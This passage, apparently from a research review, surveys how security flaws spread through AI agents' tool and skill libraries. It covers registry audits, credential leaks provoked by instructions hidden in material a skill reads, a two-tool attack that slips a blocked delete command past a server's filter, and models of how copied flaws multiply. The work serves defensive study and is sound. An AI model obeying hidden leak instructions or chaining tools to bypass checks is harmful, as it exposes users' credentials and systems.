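An experiment on accidental flaws would need to separate imitation from the mistakes a model makes without an example. It could give the same model the same tasks with three libraries: an empty one, one with the flawed `unpack_archive`, and one with the repaired version. Suppose the new tools lacked the check in 50% of cases with the empty library, 65% with the flawed example and 20% with the repaired one. Imitating the flawed tool would then have added 15 percentage points to the rate. Repairing it would cut the rate among later tools from 65% to 20%, even though none of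 them called it.

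## Audits of published agent skills and tools

Researchers set up the libraries in those experiments themselves, so the results don't show how common flaws are in the skills that people install. Public registries offer some evidence because anyone can download and examine their contents. But audits of these registries define a flaw in very different ways, and their main figures for the share of skills with flaws range from 3.1% to 26.1%.

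### A quarter of skills flagged

The higher figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the researchers collected 42,447 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills, and 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared.

A scanner first searched each skill's instructions and scripts for suspicious text, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. A second program, LLM-Guard, looked for signs such as hidden characters and passwords. Together, the two programs flagged 12,847 skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each flagged skill and decided whether the finding was real. It could confirm a finding with a confidence of 0.6, but needed 0.8 to overrule the scanner. After this review, 8,126 skills (26.1%) had at least one vulnerability.

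To measure accuracy, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and judged 63 of them vulnerable. The system had flagged 52 of the 63, or 82.5%, and eight of the other 137, or 5.8%. If $\pi$ is the true share of vulnerable skills, the system should flag

$$0.825\,\pi + 0.058\,(1-\pi)$$

of all skills. Setting this equal to 0.261 gives $\pi \approx 0.265$, so the missed skills and the false alarms almost cancel out. Liu and colleagues put the true share between 23% and 30%.

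That range applies only to their own definition of a vulnerability, which consists of 14 patterns. They sorted the skills by the most serious pattern in each:

| Most serious pattern | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| High, such as disguised code or collecting secrets | 1,619 | 5.2% |
| Medium, such as sending data to a fixed outside address | 2,522 | 8.1% |
| Low: unpinned dependencies or excessive permissions | 3,985 | 12.8% |

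Almost half of the flagged skills had only low-severity patterns. One of these patterns, the unpinned dependency, is a questionable sign of danger, because pinning dependencies to fixed versions helped keep old flaws in npm packages.

The 14 patterns don't include path traversal, SQL injection (in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input) or command injection (which does the same with system commands). A skill that contained `unpack_archive` could therefore pass this audit with no findings.

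### Code, instructions and permissions

Liu and colleagues also counted each pattern in a smaller sample of 1,218 skills, which gives a rough idea of how many findings concern code. The sample had 875 findings, with a skill counted once for each pattern it matched. Of these, 98 were instructions that manipulate the agent, 94 were excessive permissions and 156 were unpinned dependencies. The other 527, or 60%, were risky actions, such as reading stored passwords or running commands with administrator rights. Such an action may be the skill's purpose, and it differs from a coding mistake like a missing check. The sample included extra examples of rare patterns, so these shares don't apply to the registries as a whole.

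Skills for security testing are hard to classify. The system flagged 67.4% of them, but when the researchers reviewed 60 of the flagged ones, about two-thirds were doing what a legitimate testing tool has to do. Excluding this category lowers the overall rate slightly, from 26.1% to 24.8%.

The scan flagged 40.6% of skills with scripts as vulnerable, compared with 24.2% of skills without them. The paper describes skills with scripts as 2.12 times as likely to be vulnerable, but 2.12 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of flagged skills per unflagged skill in each group. The rate is about 1.7 times as high. Scripts may not be the cause of the difference, because a scanner has more to find in a skill with more code.

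Only 11.5% of the skills had scripts. At these rates, about 1,450 of the flagged skills had a script and about 6,700, or more than four in five, didn't. Some of those without scripts still include commands or short pieces of code in their instructions. This proportion could differ on other registries. In *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, had a script, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere.

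### Leaked passwords and keys

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, looked only for credential leaks and ran the skills to confirm them. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the SkillsMP registry (skillsmp.com) and used text searches and code analysis to pick out 3,156 that might leak a password or access key.

Chen and colleagues then ran each of these skills with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials, each with its own marker so they could see where it ended up. They gave the agent an ordinary task in three runs, and in three more they hid an instruction to reveal the key in material that the skill would read. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 437 of these accidental and 83 deliberate. Malicious skills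 seem to be even rarer in general, since another audit that Chen and colleagues cite confirmed 157 among 98,380.

Printing caused 1,007 of the 1,371 accidental leaks. Programmers often print a value while testing a program and forget to remove the line. This usually does little harm on the programmer's own computer. But an agent program adds whatever a skill prints to the text the model reads, so a later question or a hostile web page can get the model to repeat it. As with `unpack_archive`, the danger comes from using working code in a setting its author hadn't considered.

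In 107 skills, the author had written a credential directly into the files. Developers fixed 91.6% of these cases after Chen and colleagues reported them, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks. The owner can make every copy of a key useless by cancelling it, without having to find the copies, whereas a flaw such as a missing path check has to be fixed in each copy.

Most of the credentials in public skills may no longer work. Holzbauer and colleagues searched 238,180 skills and found only 12 working credentials. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because they counted credentials left in the files whether or not the service still accepted them.

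### Copies with small changes

The forks that kept old credentials have a known origin, but most skills don't list theirs. For *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for clones. They downloaded skill files from SkillsMP and kept the 137,470 that had enough text to compare.

A skill file usually has three parts: metadata at the top, such as a name and a description, then instructions in prose, and blocks of code among them. The detector, SkillReuse, turns each part into a list of numbers that represents its vocabulary, and gives every pair of skills a similarity score for each part. It multiplies these scores in pairs, so that a match in two parts at once can count for more than the two matches separately. With a score for the whole text and one for its layout, this makes eight numbers, $x_1$ to $x_8$, which SkillReuse combines into a probability:

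$$P(\text{clone}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_8x_8)}}$$

The weights $w_1$ to $w_8$ and the constant $b$ come from 300 pairs whose relationship Zhu and colleagues already knew.

One pair of skills shows why metadata, prose and code should be compared separately. The original skill, which contains 26 blocks of code, teaches an agent to test whether a website lets one user open another user's records. Another author moved the material into 24 separate files and left only links to them in the main file. The two versions had similarity scores of about 0.95 for metadata and 0.60 for prose, but zero for code because the new main file had none. A detector that compared only code would have missed the pair, even though the new version still named the original author.

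SkillReuse recognised 139 of the 150 true clones among the 300 test pairs and wrongly matched seven of the 150 unrelated ones. The 11 it missed were all Type 4 clones, which do the same job with different text. For the full collection, Zhu and colleagues used a stricter threshold:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Skills compared | 137,470 |
| Exact duplicates | 14.6% |
| Skills with at least one clone | 66.8% |
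| Clone pairs | 1.06 million |
| Clone pairs with two different authors | 95.3% |

Most of the similarity is therefore between skills that somebody has changed, so a search for identical files would miss it. Some accounts republish other people's skills in bulk, but even without the ten largest accounts, 56.1% of skills had a clone.

The exact duplicates are certain, but the 66.8% depends on the threshold and rises to 89.0% with the loosest one tested. That figure may also include many false matches. SkillReuse scored about 5 billion pairs in full, and if it wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000, about 500,000 of the 1.06 million clone pairs would be false. A test with 150 unrelated pairs is too small to rule out an error rate that low. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that precision may differ in a collection where nearly all pairs are unrelated.

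Even a correct match may not be a copy, because two people who ask the same model for a skill on the same subject may get similar files. SkillReuse also reads only the main skill file, so it would miss a script that someone copied into an otherwise different skill.

### How often related skills share a pattern

To see how often clones share a weakness, Zhu and colleagues searched the whole collection for simple text patterns linked to security problems. They found 938 matching skills, whose clone links led to 6,376 related skills by 2,301 authors.

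The figure of 6,376 is not a count of flawed skills. The related skill also contained the pattern in only 2,676 of the 16,587 clone links (16%). The paper's introduction describes these as 2,676 skills, but its results show that they are links, and several links can lead to the same skill.

| Pattern in the first skill | Skills matched | Clone links | Links where the clone also has it |
|---|---|---|---|
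| Strings for attacking web pages | 613 | 10,224 | 15% |
| Strings for attacking databases | 232 | 5,723 | 22% |
| Passwords or keys in the file | 72 | 687 | 12% |
| Code that runs arbitrary input | 64 | 1,379 | 8% |
| Commands that give an attacker remote control | 37 | 338 | 48% |
| Unsafe use of system commands | 24 | 210 | 10% |

Many of the matches are intentional. A skill that teaches an agent to test websites has to contain attack strings, and the two largest groups of matches consist of such strings. Passwords left in a file, code that runs arbitrary input and unsafe system commands are closer to accidental flaws. For these, 8% to 12% of the links led to another skill with the same pattern.

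These percentages aren't rates of spread. The links have no direction, so they don't show which skill came first. A clone without the pattern may have lost it, or both skills may come from an older one that never had it. The pattern search could also miss a flaw that someone had reworded. At 16%, a reviewer would need to check about six links to find one with the same pattern. That is far less work than reading the whole registry, but each related skill still needs its own check.

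### Servers for the Model Context Protocol

Skills are mostly text, whereas a Model Context Protocol server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Audits of these servers therefore deal more with ordinary coding flaws.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of problem. The scan reported at least one serious finding in 11.1% of them. Kraishan then checked 294 findings by hand and multiplied each rate by the share of findings that proved correct. This lowered the share of servers with serious findings to about 7.6%. Only seven of the 42 command injection findings checked were correct, so the rate for that problem fell from 1.06% to 0.18%. Servers that accept network connections without proper protection were much more common, at 6.8% after correction.

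The true figure could be higher, because path traversal wasn't one of the eight kinds and Kraishan found real problems in two of 120 files (1.7%) that the scanner had passed. If those 120 were typical of the almost 250,000 files scanned, the scanner missed problems in about 4,000 files, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings it reported. An earlier study by Hasan and colleagues, which Kraishan cites, found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 servers. The studies used different scanners and definitions, so the similarity between their rates doesn't confirm either one.

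Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) report a larger count in *Agent Smith in Action*. Their program follows data through a server's code and uses a language model to propose attacks. It produced 27,123 reports for 10,121 servers collected in 2025. About two-thirds concerned injection or unauthorized access, which includes path traversal. The researchers tested all 150 reports for a sample of 100 servers and got 124 of the attacks to work. That success rate may not hold for the full collection, which had 2.7 reports per server compared with 1.5 in the sample. Several reports can also describe the same mistake.

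In 19 of the 124 confirmed cases, the attack needed two or more tools. For example, one server has a tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. The second tool checks only the command it receives, so an attacker can use the first tool to write a script that contains `rm` and the second to run it. When Zha and colleagues tried the last tool alone in each of the 19 cases, the attack never worked.

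When an agent reuses tools by calling them, adding a new tool can make its library unsafe even if every tool passed its own check. Someone looking for the flawed tool may also find nothing clearly wrong, because the weakness comes from what two tools allow together.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 running servers on the open internet in July 2026 and reported 68 vulnerabilities, including ordinary flaws such as SQL injection and path traversal. One server can have several vulnerabilities, so fewer than 68 servers may have been vulnerable.

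A clean audit result may not last, because servers can change while keeping the same name. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in Kraishan's data, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping their identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host. The registry doesn't record the definitions of a server's tools, so it can't show when a tool began to behave differently. Agents that call a changed tool get the new behaviour automatically, as `fetch_dataset` does when `unpack_archive` changes.

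### Skills written by people and by agents

None of these audits separates the skills that agents wrote from those that people wrote. According to Zhu and colleagues, skills usually have no provenance fields or version histories, and an author's account name doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the text. The same collection can also contain both kinds. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, lists OpenClaw's skills as both self-generated and written by the community.

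Chen and colleagues come closest to a comparison. They found a mention of an AI assistant, such as Copilot or Claude, in the project's change history in 72% of the cases with a credential in the files. They conclude that code generation tools spread insecure habits, but they don't give the same percentage for skills without leaked credentials. If assistants had also helped with 72% of those, the figure would show only that most authors use them. A mention in the history also isn't evidence of who wrote the line with the credential. An author asking an assistant for help is also a different case from an agent saving a skill that nobody reads.

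Private libraries are even harder to study, because programs that collect skills from registries can't reach them. Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to companies' private skills, which could be more or less secure than public ones. People may tidy a skill before publishing it, which would leave more flaws in private ones, but a private tool may also receive fewer files from strangers. The clone rates are even less likely to apply, because 95.3% of the public pairs link different authors, while one model may have written nearly everything in a private library.

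Researchers could get better evidence by scanning volunteers' libraries. In Hermes, they could separate unchanged downloads from the rest with the check that the update command uses. They would also need a record of who or what created each file to tell skills written by the agent from those written by the user.

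## Predicting how a flaw spreads in an agent's library

The audits can't show how a flaw spreads inside a private library, and the experiments with agents lasted only a few rounds of work. A prediction therefore has to combine separate measurements. It also depends on whether new tools call the flawed tool or repeat its code.

### Tools that call the flawed one

Suppose six tools call `unpack_archive` and 15 more call one of those six. To find them, the library's owner lists every tool that calls `unpack_archive`, adds every tool that calls one on the list, and repeats that second step until the list stops growing. The list has 21 exposed tools, and one repair to `unpack_archive` fixes them all. If the agent had pasted the loop into those 21 tools, the owner would have 22 pieces of code to fix.

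Some of the 21 may never open an archive from a stranger, so an attacker may be able to reach fewer of them.

The number of callers a tool has varies widely between systems. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two older systems that store their own work. One of them, LEGO-Prover, saves small mathematical results, called lemmas, for later proofs. It seldom reused a lemma and never reused one twice. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), suggests that the lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. The Yunjue agent, by contrast, relied heavily on a few general tools. No typical figure exists, so an owner would need to count the calls in their own library.

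### The reproduction number

When a model imitates a flawed tool, the new tool can become an example for the next one. Wu and colleagues treat this as a branching process, a type of model that epidemiologists use to work out whether an infection will spread or die out. The reproduction number, $\rho$, is the average number of new flawed tools that one flawed tool gives rise to in the next round:

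$$\rho = c \times q \times \phi$$

Here $c$ is the chance that an agent repeats the flaw after retrieving the tool, $q$ is the number of times agents retrieve the tool per round, and $\phi$ is the share of new tools that the library keeps.

If agents retrieve `unpack_archive` four times in a round and $c$ is 0.11, those retrievals lead to 0.44 new flawed tools on average. If the library keeps half of all new tools, $\rho$ is 0.22. A library with 100 such tools would then gain about 22 descendants in the next round, five in the round after and then one, so the lineage dies out. If $c$ is 0.5, $\rho$ is 1 and each flawed tool replaces itself on average. When $\rho$ is above 1, the number of flawed tools tends to grow, although a single lineage can still die out by chance.

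Pasted code fits the same formula, because an agent can also retrieve and reuse a tool that contains a pasted loop. The only difference is that the owner will find the loop more easily.

The formula counts descendants from only one round, but many libraries keep tools for much longer. If `unpack_archive` stays for five rounds, with four retrievals in each, agents have 20 chances to imitate it. The result is $0.11 \times 20 \times 0.5 = 1.1$, above the threshold. In a library that seldom deletes anything, $q$ should therefore cover a tool's whole life, though it may stop growing as newer tools replace the old one in search results.

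### How much does a flawed example add?

Wu and colleagues' $c$ includes every new tool that repeats the pattern after a retrieval, even if the model would have written the pattern anyway. The measure therefore works best for code that a model would rarely write by itself. In the hypothetical experiment with three libraries, 65% of new tools lacked the path check when the model had the flawed `unpack_archive` to read, but imitation accounted for only 15 of those 65 percentage points. With the same four retrievals and half of new tools kept, a $c$ of 0.65 gives $\rho = 1.3$, which predicts growth. A $c$ of 0.15 gives $\rho = 0.3$.

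DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 11.1% rate of repeating harmful code has the same problem. The search found a planted tool for only 78.4% of tasks, so the rate per retrieval is about 14%, which would raise the first example's $\rho$ from 0.22 to 0.28. But 13.7% of the model's tasks produced a match even in the control, so imitation may explain little or none of the 11.1%.

A library's records can't show whether similar tools came from imitation or from one model writing the same code twice. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) describe the same problem with people in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Friends may behave alike because they influence each other, or because they were already alike when they became friends. Observation alone can't separate the two without strong assumptions. To test for imitation in a tool library, researchers therefore have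 to change the example the agent sees while keeping the task the same.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), three recent agents wrote web applications for 96 tasks, each in a project with up to five existing applications that the new one didn't need. On average, the share of new applications that both worked and were secure was 3.4 percentage points lower when the existing applications were insecure than when there were none, and 4.4 points higher when they were secure. When the researchers also told the agents to follow the existing style, path traversal was among the flaws that increased most if the existing applications had the same flaw. Existing applications whose flaws didn't apply to the task had little consistent effect.

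The effect was much larger when the agents needed the surrounding code. Sun and colleagues removed a section from real C and C++ projects and asked five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to fill it in. The tasks came in pairs that differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the project had the relevant safety check. Across 20 pairs, the agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the check was missing, and the gap for individual agents ranged from 25 to 49 points. The researchers asked three of the agents to explain their flawed code, and in 76.5% of cases the agents said they had followed similar flawed code.

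If we use the average effects of 3.4 and 35.4 points as rough values of $c$, with $q = 4$ and $\phi = 0.5$, we get $\rho = 0.07$ and 0.71. The largest gap, 49 points, gives 0.98. These values are probably too high for one flawed tool, because the agents could often see several insecure examples. The C and C++ gap also includes the benefit of good examples, since those tasks had no version without related code.

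*SoK* (2025), a study of AI coding tools with the same short title as the survey of agent skills, found hardly any effect from showing six models vulnerable rather than repaired code. The vulnerable examples increased flaws by 1.0% to 5.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while the baseline rate of flaws was 45%. The test used short functions, which may explain part of the contrast with Sun and colleagues' results. A stored tool probably falls between the two settings, because the agent doesn't have to use it, but the search returned it because it does similar work.

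### Where the model got it wrong

Wu and colleagues tested their formula on the libraries from which they had removed the planted tools. To estimate $q$, they added each new harmful tool alone to the original library and counted how many tasks retrieved it. They then compared the predicted $\rho$ with the average growth per round in the share of tasks that added a harmful tool.

| Model | $c$ | $q$ | $\phi$ | Predicted $\rho$ | Observed growth |
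|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.442 | 18.25 | 0.910 | 7.33 | 1.145 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.317 | 18.50 | 0.758 | 4.44 | 1.035 |
| Devstral | 0.517 | 16.68 | 0.760 | 6.55 | 0.983 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.200 | 6.54 | 0.993 | 1.30 | 0.871 |
| MiniMax | 0.308 | 5.86 | 0.984 | 1.78 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.450 | 12.30 | 0.995 | 5.51 | 0.457 |

The formula predicted growth for all six models, but only Qwen3 and Gemma 4 had any. Its predictions were between 1.5 and 12 times too high. Part of the gap was unavoidable, because the share of tasks can't exceed 100%. Qwen3 started at about 35%, so over five rounds it couldn't have grown by an average factor of more than about 1.24 per round.

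DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the largest error. It copied readily, and its harmful tools were easy to retrieve when tested one at a time. But in the full library, the search didn't return any of them in 765 tasks, so the true $q$ was zero, and so was $\rho$. The same happened with MiniMax.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to crowding. DeepSeek's tools each suited a narrow group of tasks, so they competed with one another and with the model's harmless tools for the same five places in the search results. The researchers haven't tested which of these tools pushed the harmful ones out. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 wrote more general tools, which kept appearing in the results for unrelated tasks.

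Weaker copying doesn't explain the collapse. Among the four models that still retrieved harmful tools, Devstral copied its own versions about as often as the planted ones, and the other three copied their own 34% to 44% more often.

The value of $c$ also varies with the task. Qwen3 added a harmful tool in 86.7% of the tasks that best matched the planted tools, but in 36.6% of tasks in the main test. Retrieval rates were similar, at 84% or more for the closely matched tasks and 78.4% in the main test, so most of the difference came from copying. To use the formula, an owner should therefore measure $q$ in the full library and $c$ on the tasks the agent does.

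### Flaws without a flawed parent

The formula leaves out flawed tools that the model would have written even without an example. A short calculation can add them, though the figures here are hypothetical and don't come from Wu and colleagues.

Suppose $b$ new flawed tools arise independently in each round. If agents wrote $n$ flawed tools in one round, they will write $b + \rho n$ in the next. With $b = 10$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the numbers are 10, 16, 19.6 and 21.8 in the first four rounds, and they slowly approach 25. At that level, the number no longer changes from one round to the next:

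$$n = b + \rho n, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{b}{1-\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.22$, the level is about 12.8. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) gives the same result for any branching process with a steady supply of newcomers and $\rho$ below 1.

An owner can use this result to decide whether to work on imitation or on the model's own mistakes, $b$. At $\rho = 0.22$, stopping all imitation would lower the number from 12.8 to 10, while halving $b$ would lower it to 6.4. Halving $b$ does more whenever $\rho$ is below 0.5, and stopping imitation does more above that.

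The calculation holds only while flawed tools are a small share of the library. If an agent retrieves two flawed tools for one task, it still writes only one new tool, so the two can't have separate descendants. Flawed tools also start to displace each other from the search results, which lowers $q$. And $b$ may fall over time, because an agent whose library already covers its work writes fewer new tools.

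An owner can also use the formula in reverse to find $\rho$. If 10 of the 25 flawed tools from a round have no flawed parent, $\rho$ is $1 - 10/25 = 0.6$. Epidemiologists do the same for measles, counting cases from abroad as the newcomers. In Iran, 21% of cases from 2014 to 2016 came from abroad, which gave a reproduction number of 0.79, according to *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran*. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States* describes an outbreak in which 40 cases led to 91 more. Dividing 91 by the total of 131 gives 0.69, the same as the study's main estimate.

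This method requires knowing where each case came from. Investigators couldn't identify the source of 19% of the Iranian outbreaks, and if a library doesn't record which tools the agent read, they can't identify the source of any case. The estimate will also be too high if it counts tools that would have had the flaw even if the agent hadn't read a flawed example.

### Which quantities have human data

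| Quantity | Closest measurement from people | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tools exposed through calls | Dependency counts for npm, PyPI and Maven | A package may contain hundreds of functions |
| Retrievals, $q$ | Clicks on search results | A person chooses what to open |
| Chance of copying, $c$ | None | Studies count copies, not decisions against copying |
| Share kept, $\phi$ | None | Copied code seldom returns to the site it came from |
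| Independent flaws, $b$ | None per round of work | Security tests of models are a better guide |
| Life of a flawed copy | Stack Overflow snippets and copied libpng files | No single owner controlled the copies |

The closest candidate for estimating $c$ is Fischer and colleagues' search of Android apps. It shows how many apps contained an insecure snippet, but not how many programmers read the snippet without copying it.

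The evidence on $q$ is better. In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) had 192 developers search for help with encryption tasks. The top three results received 79% of the clicks. They estimated a 22.8% chance that at least one of those three results led to insecure code on Stack Overflow, and a 9.2% chance that at least one led to secure code.

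They then asked 218 developers to write code using either ordinary Google Search or a version that ranked secure examples higher and insecure ones lower. Developers who searched more submitted more secure solutions when they used the modified version, but searching more made little difference with ordinary Google Search. This is good evidence that changing what people find affects the code they write, which the formula assumes is also true of agents.

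### Do agents spread flaws more easily than people?

Agents can produce new generations of code much faster than programmers can. Wu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all 153 tasks in about half an hour. When programmers copied a Stack Overflow snippet before anyone had pointed out its flaw, the warning came an average of nearly three years after the copying. An agent could write many generations of flawed tools in that time.

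Agents like Voyager receive the full code of each tool they retrieve, while a programmer may take just one line. This gives the model more flawed code to follow, though it would also see any warning written in the file.

A library written by one model is likely to contain the same mistakes repeatedly. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model had its own pattern of flaws, which carried over between unrelated kinds of application. Switching to another model may not help much. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found that the ten most frequent flaws of each of eight models covered only 11 CWE types in total. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models given the same tasks all wrote path traversal flaws into their folder-watching scripts.

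Flaws are easier to fix in a private library than in public code. Researchers who report flaws in public projects depend on the maintainers to act, but the owner of a private library can search every tool, test each one with a hostile archive and replace the unsafe ones on the same day. The owner can also have each tool audited before it is stored, which generally cut the share of flawed tools by more than half in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026). The owner loses this control once other people have installed copies.

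Reuse doesn't always make code less secure. *Novice programmers strategies for online resource use* (2023) cites a study of 1,244 open-source projects in which code reuse predicted neither the presence nor the absence of vulnerabilities. People and agents can also copy secure code, as Sun and colleagues' results with secure neighbours show.

The human studies are most useful for counting exposed callers and for showing how long neglected copies can last. They are little help in predicting how fast a flaw will multiply in an agent's library, because $c$ and $\phi$ have no human counterpart and agents work at a different speed.

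### Predictions and how to test them

**Flaws in general-purpose helpers will spread furthest**, because agents retrieve these tools for more kinds of task. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, three of the eight planted tools accounted for 62% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's harmful copies, with the most coming from the tools for running tests and checking syntax. The model added a harmful tool in 84% of tasks from pytest, a program for testing software, but in none from SymPy, a mathematics library. Researchers could test this by leaving the same check out of a general file helper in one library and a specialised tool in another. The prediction would be wrong if the specialised tool led to just as many new flawed tools over the same mix of tasks.

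**Deleting the first flawed tool will often not stop the flaw from spreading.** Agents can still imitate the tool's descendants, although crowding may stop the spread, as it did for DeepSeek. To test this, researchers could delete the tool after agents had imitated it and compare the library with one that had never contained it. The comparison is necessary because the model will keep making some mistakes on its own. The prediction would be wrong if, for most models and kinds of task, agents soon wrote flawed tools at the same rate with both libraries.

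**Shared libraries will widen a flaw's reach.** More agents can retrieve the flawed tool, which raises $q$. Lin and colleagues also expect shared knowledge to carry problems from one agent to others, but they did not measure this. A larger library might partly offset the effect. When Wu and colleagues reduced the number of harmless tools from 232 to 64, the share of tasks that added a harmful tool rose from 41.8% to 60.1%, so adding harmless tools should make each retrieval of a flawed one less likely. A test could give ten agents a shared library containing one flawed tool, and give ten other agents private libraries, one of which contains that tool. If both groups did the same tasks and the sharing group wrote no more flawed tools in total, the prediction would be wrong.

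**The same flaw will return after a complete clean-up if the model and the tasks stay the same.** This follows from $b$, the number of flawed tools the model writes without a flawed example to imitate. An owner could test this by emptying the library and having the agent repeat its earlier work several times. If the flaw didn't return, its earlier spread would have depended much more on the stored examples than on the model's own tendency to write it.

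## Provenance: recording where a tool came from

To find out which flawed tools may have come from an earlier one, an owner needs to know what the agent had read when it wrote them. This is part of a tool's provenance, the record of where it came from, who or what made it, and how. npm and PyPI already publish provenance for some packages, and their experience shows which problems it can solve.

### Signatures and build attestations

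A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly this file, because changing a single character makes the check fail. Managing the keys is harder. When PyPI (2024) reviewed the signatures that projects had uploaded under the older PGP system, it found many that nobody could verify.

Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Suppose the maintainer of `archive-kit` publishes it with GitHub Actions, which runs a project's release steps (its workflow) on GitHub's computers. Signing then works like this:

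1. The signing program creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. GitHub gives the workflow a token that identifies the project and the workflow.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the temporary key to that identity. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
4. The program signs the package and throws the secret key away.
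5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and the time.

Anyone who installs the package can check the signature against the certificate and use the log to confirm that the signing happened within the ten minutes. Nobody can later alter or remove a log entry unnoticed, but Sigstore's *Security model* says this depends on someone monitoring the log.

Once the user knows which workflow signed the file, a build attestation can add how the file was made. It is a signed statement in a format defined by SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public specification. An npm attestation links the package to the exact version of the source code and to the build steps, as GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explains. Since July 2025, npm has produced one by default for projects that use trusted publishing (GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally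 available*, 2025). With trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from a named workflow instead of relying on a stored password or token. PyPI's attestations also build on trusted publishing. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped design them, says the aim was to have them on by default without making anyone manage keys.

If a project deletes its source repository or makes it private, npm can no longer establish the package's provenance and shows an error, according to GitHub's *npm provenance general availability* (2023).

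None of these steps examines what the code does. If the maintainer of `archive-kit` forgets the path check and publishes version 1.4.0 in the usual way, every line of the attestation will be true and the package will still have the flaw.

### Accurate records of bad packages

In May 2026, attackers ran their own code inside the release workflow of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and published 84 malicious package files. Each file had a valid attestation with the correct repository and workflow. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attestations were accurate because the legitimate workflow had produced the files.

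npm's attestations meet SLSA Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another or reaching the signing keys, which would have prevented this attack. But it wouldn't prevent accidental flaws in the source code, which the service would still build into the package.

Both workflow runs that published the malicious files ended in failure because a test had detected a problem. The standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the run succeeded. A record for an agent's tool should therefore include the test results as well as the origin.

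### How many packages have provenance

Adoption figures range from 2% to 51%, depending on what the researchers counted. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, examined the latest release of each package in npm, PyPI and the registries for Rust and Ruby. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. In one of his samples, 13.7% of the randomly chosen candidates met that condition. PyPI (2025) counted uploaded files, which gives more weight to projects that release often.

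| What was counted | Share with provenance |
|---|---|
| Latest releases in four registries, 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Random npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% |

Solarin and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could rebuild a package from its source and get a matching file. This worked much more often for packages with provenance, but most of the advantage remained when the researchers ignored the provenance and worked out the source version from other clues. For the same packages, using the provenance changed the share of matches by between -0.9 and +3.6 percentage points. Projects that adopt provenance seem to have tidier release processes anyway, so if their packages also turned out to have fewer flaws, the provenance might not be the reason.

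### When a missing record blocks a repair

pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker provenance than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro tried it on the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages. The latest versions of 16 failed to install, 14 of them because of a single release, version 6.3.1 of semver. That release was a security fix, which a maintainer had added by hand to an older series of the package, without the provenance that newer releases had.

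The rule also missed the malicious releases in seven of 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, because the earlier releases had no provenance to compare with.

A change in provenance can still be a good reason to look more closely. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes how a Python lock file can store attestation details so that a release made in an unusual way stands out. But a tool library that simply preferred tools with complete records could repeat pnpm's mistake. The maintainers of uuid, another npm package, published a security fix by hand in April 2026, and pnpm's rule refuses it. The rule accepts the same fix as released five days later through their usual workflow. Similarly, if the owner repaired `unpack_archive` by hand, the library might keep choosing the flawed version because its record was more complete. The repair needs a record too, with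 the owner as its author.

### Records that depend on goodwill

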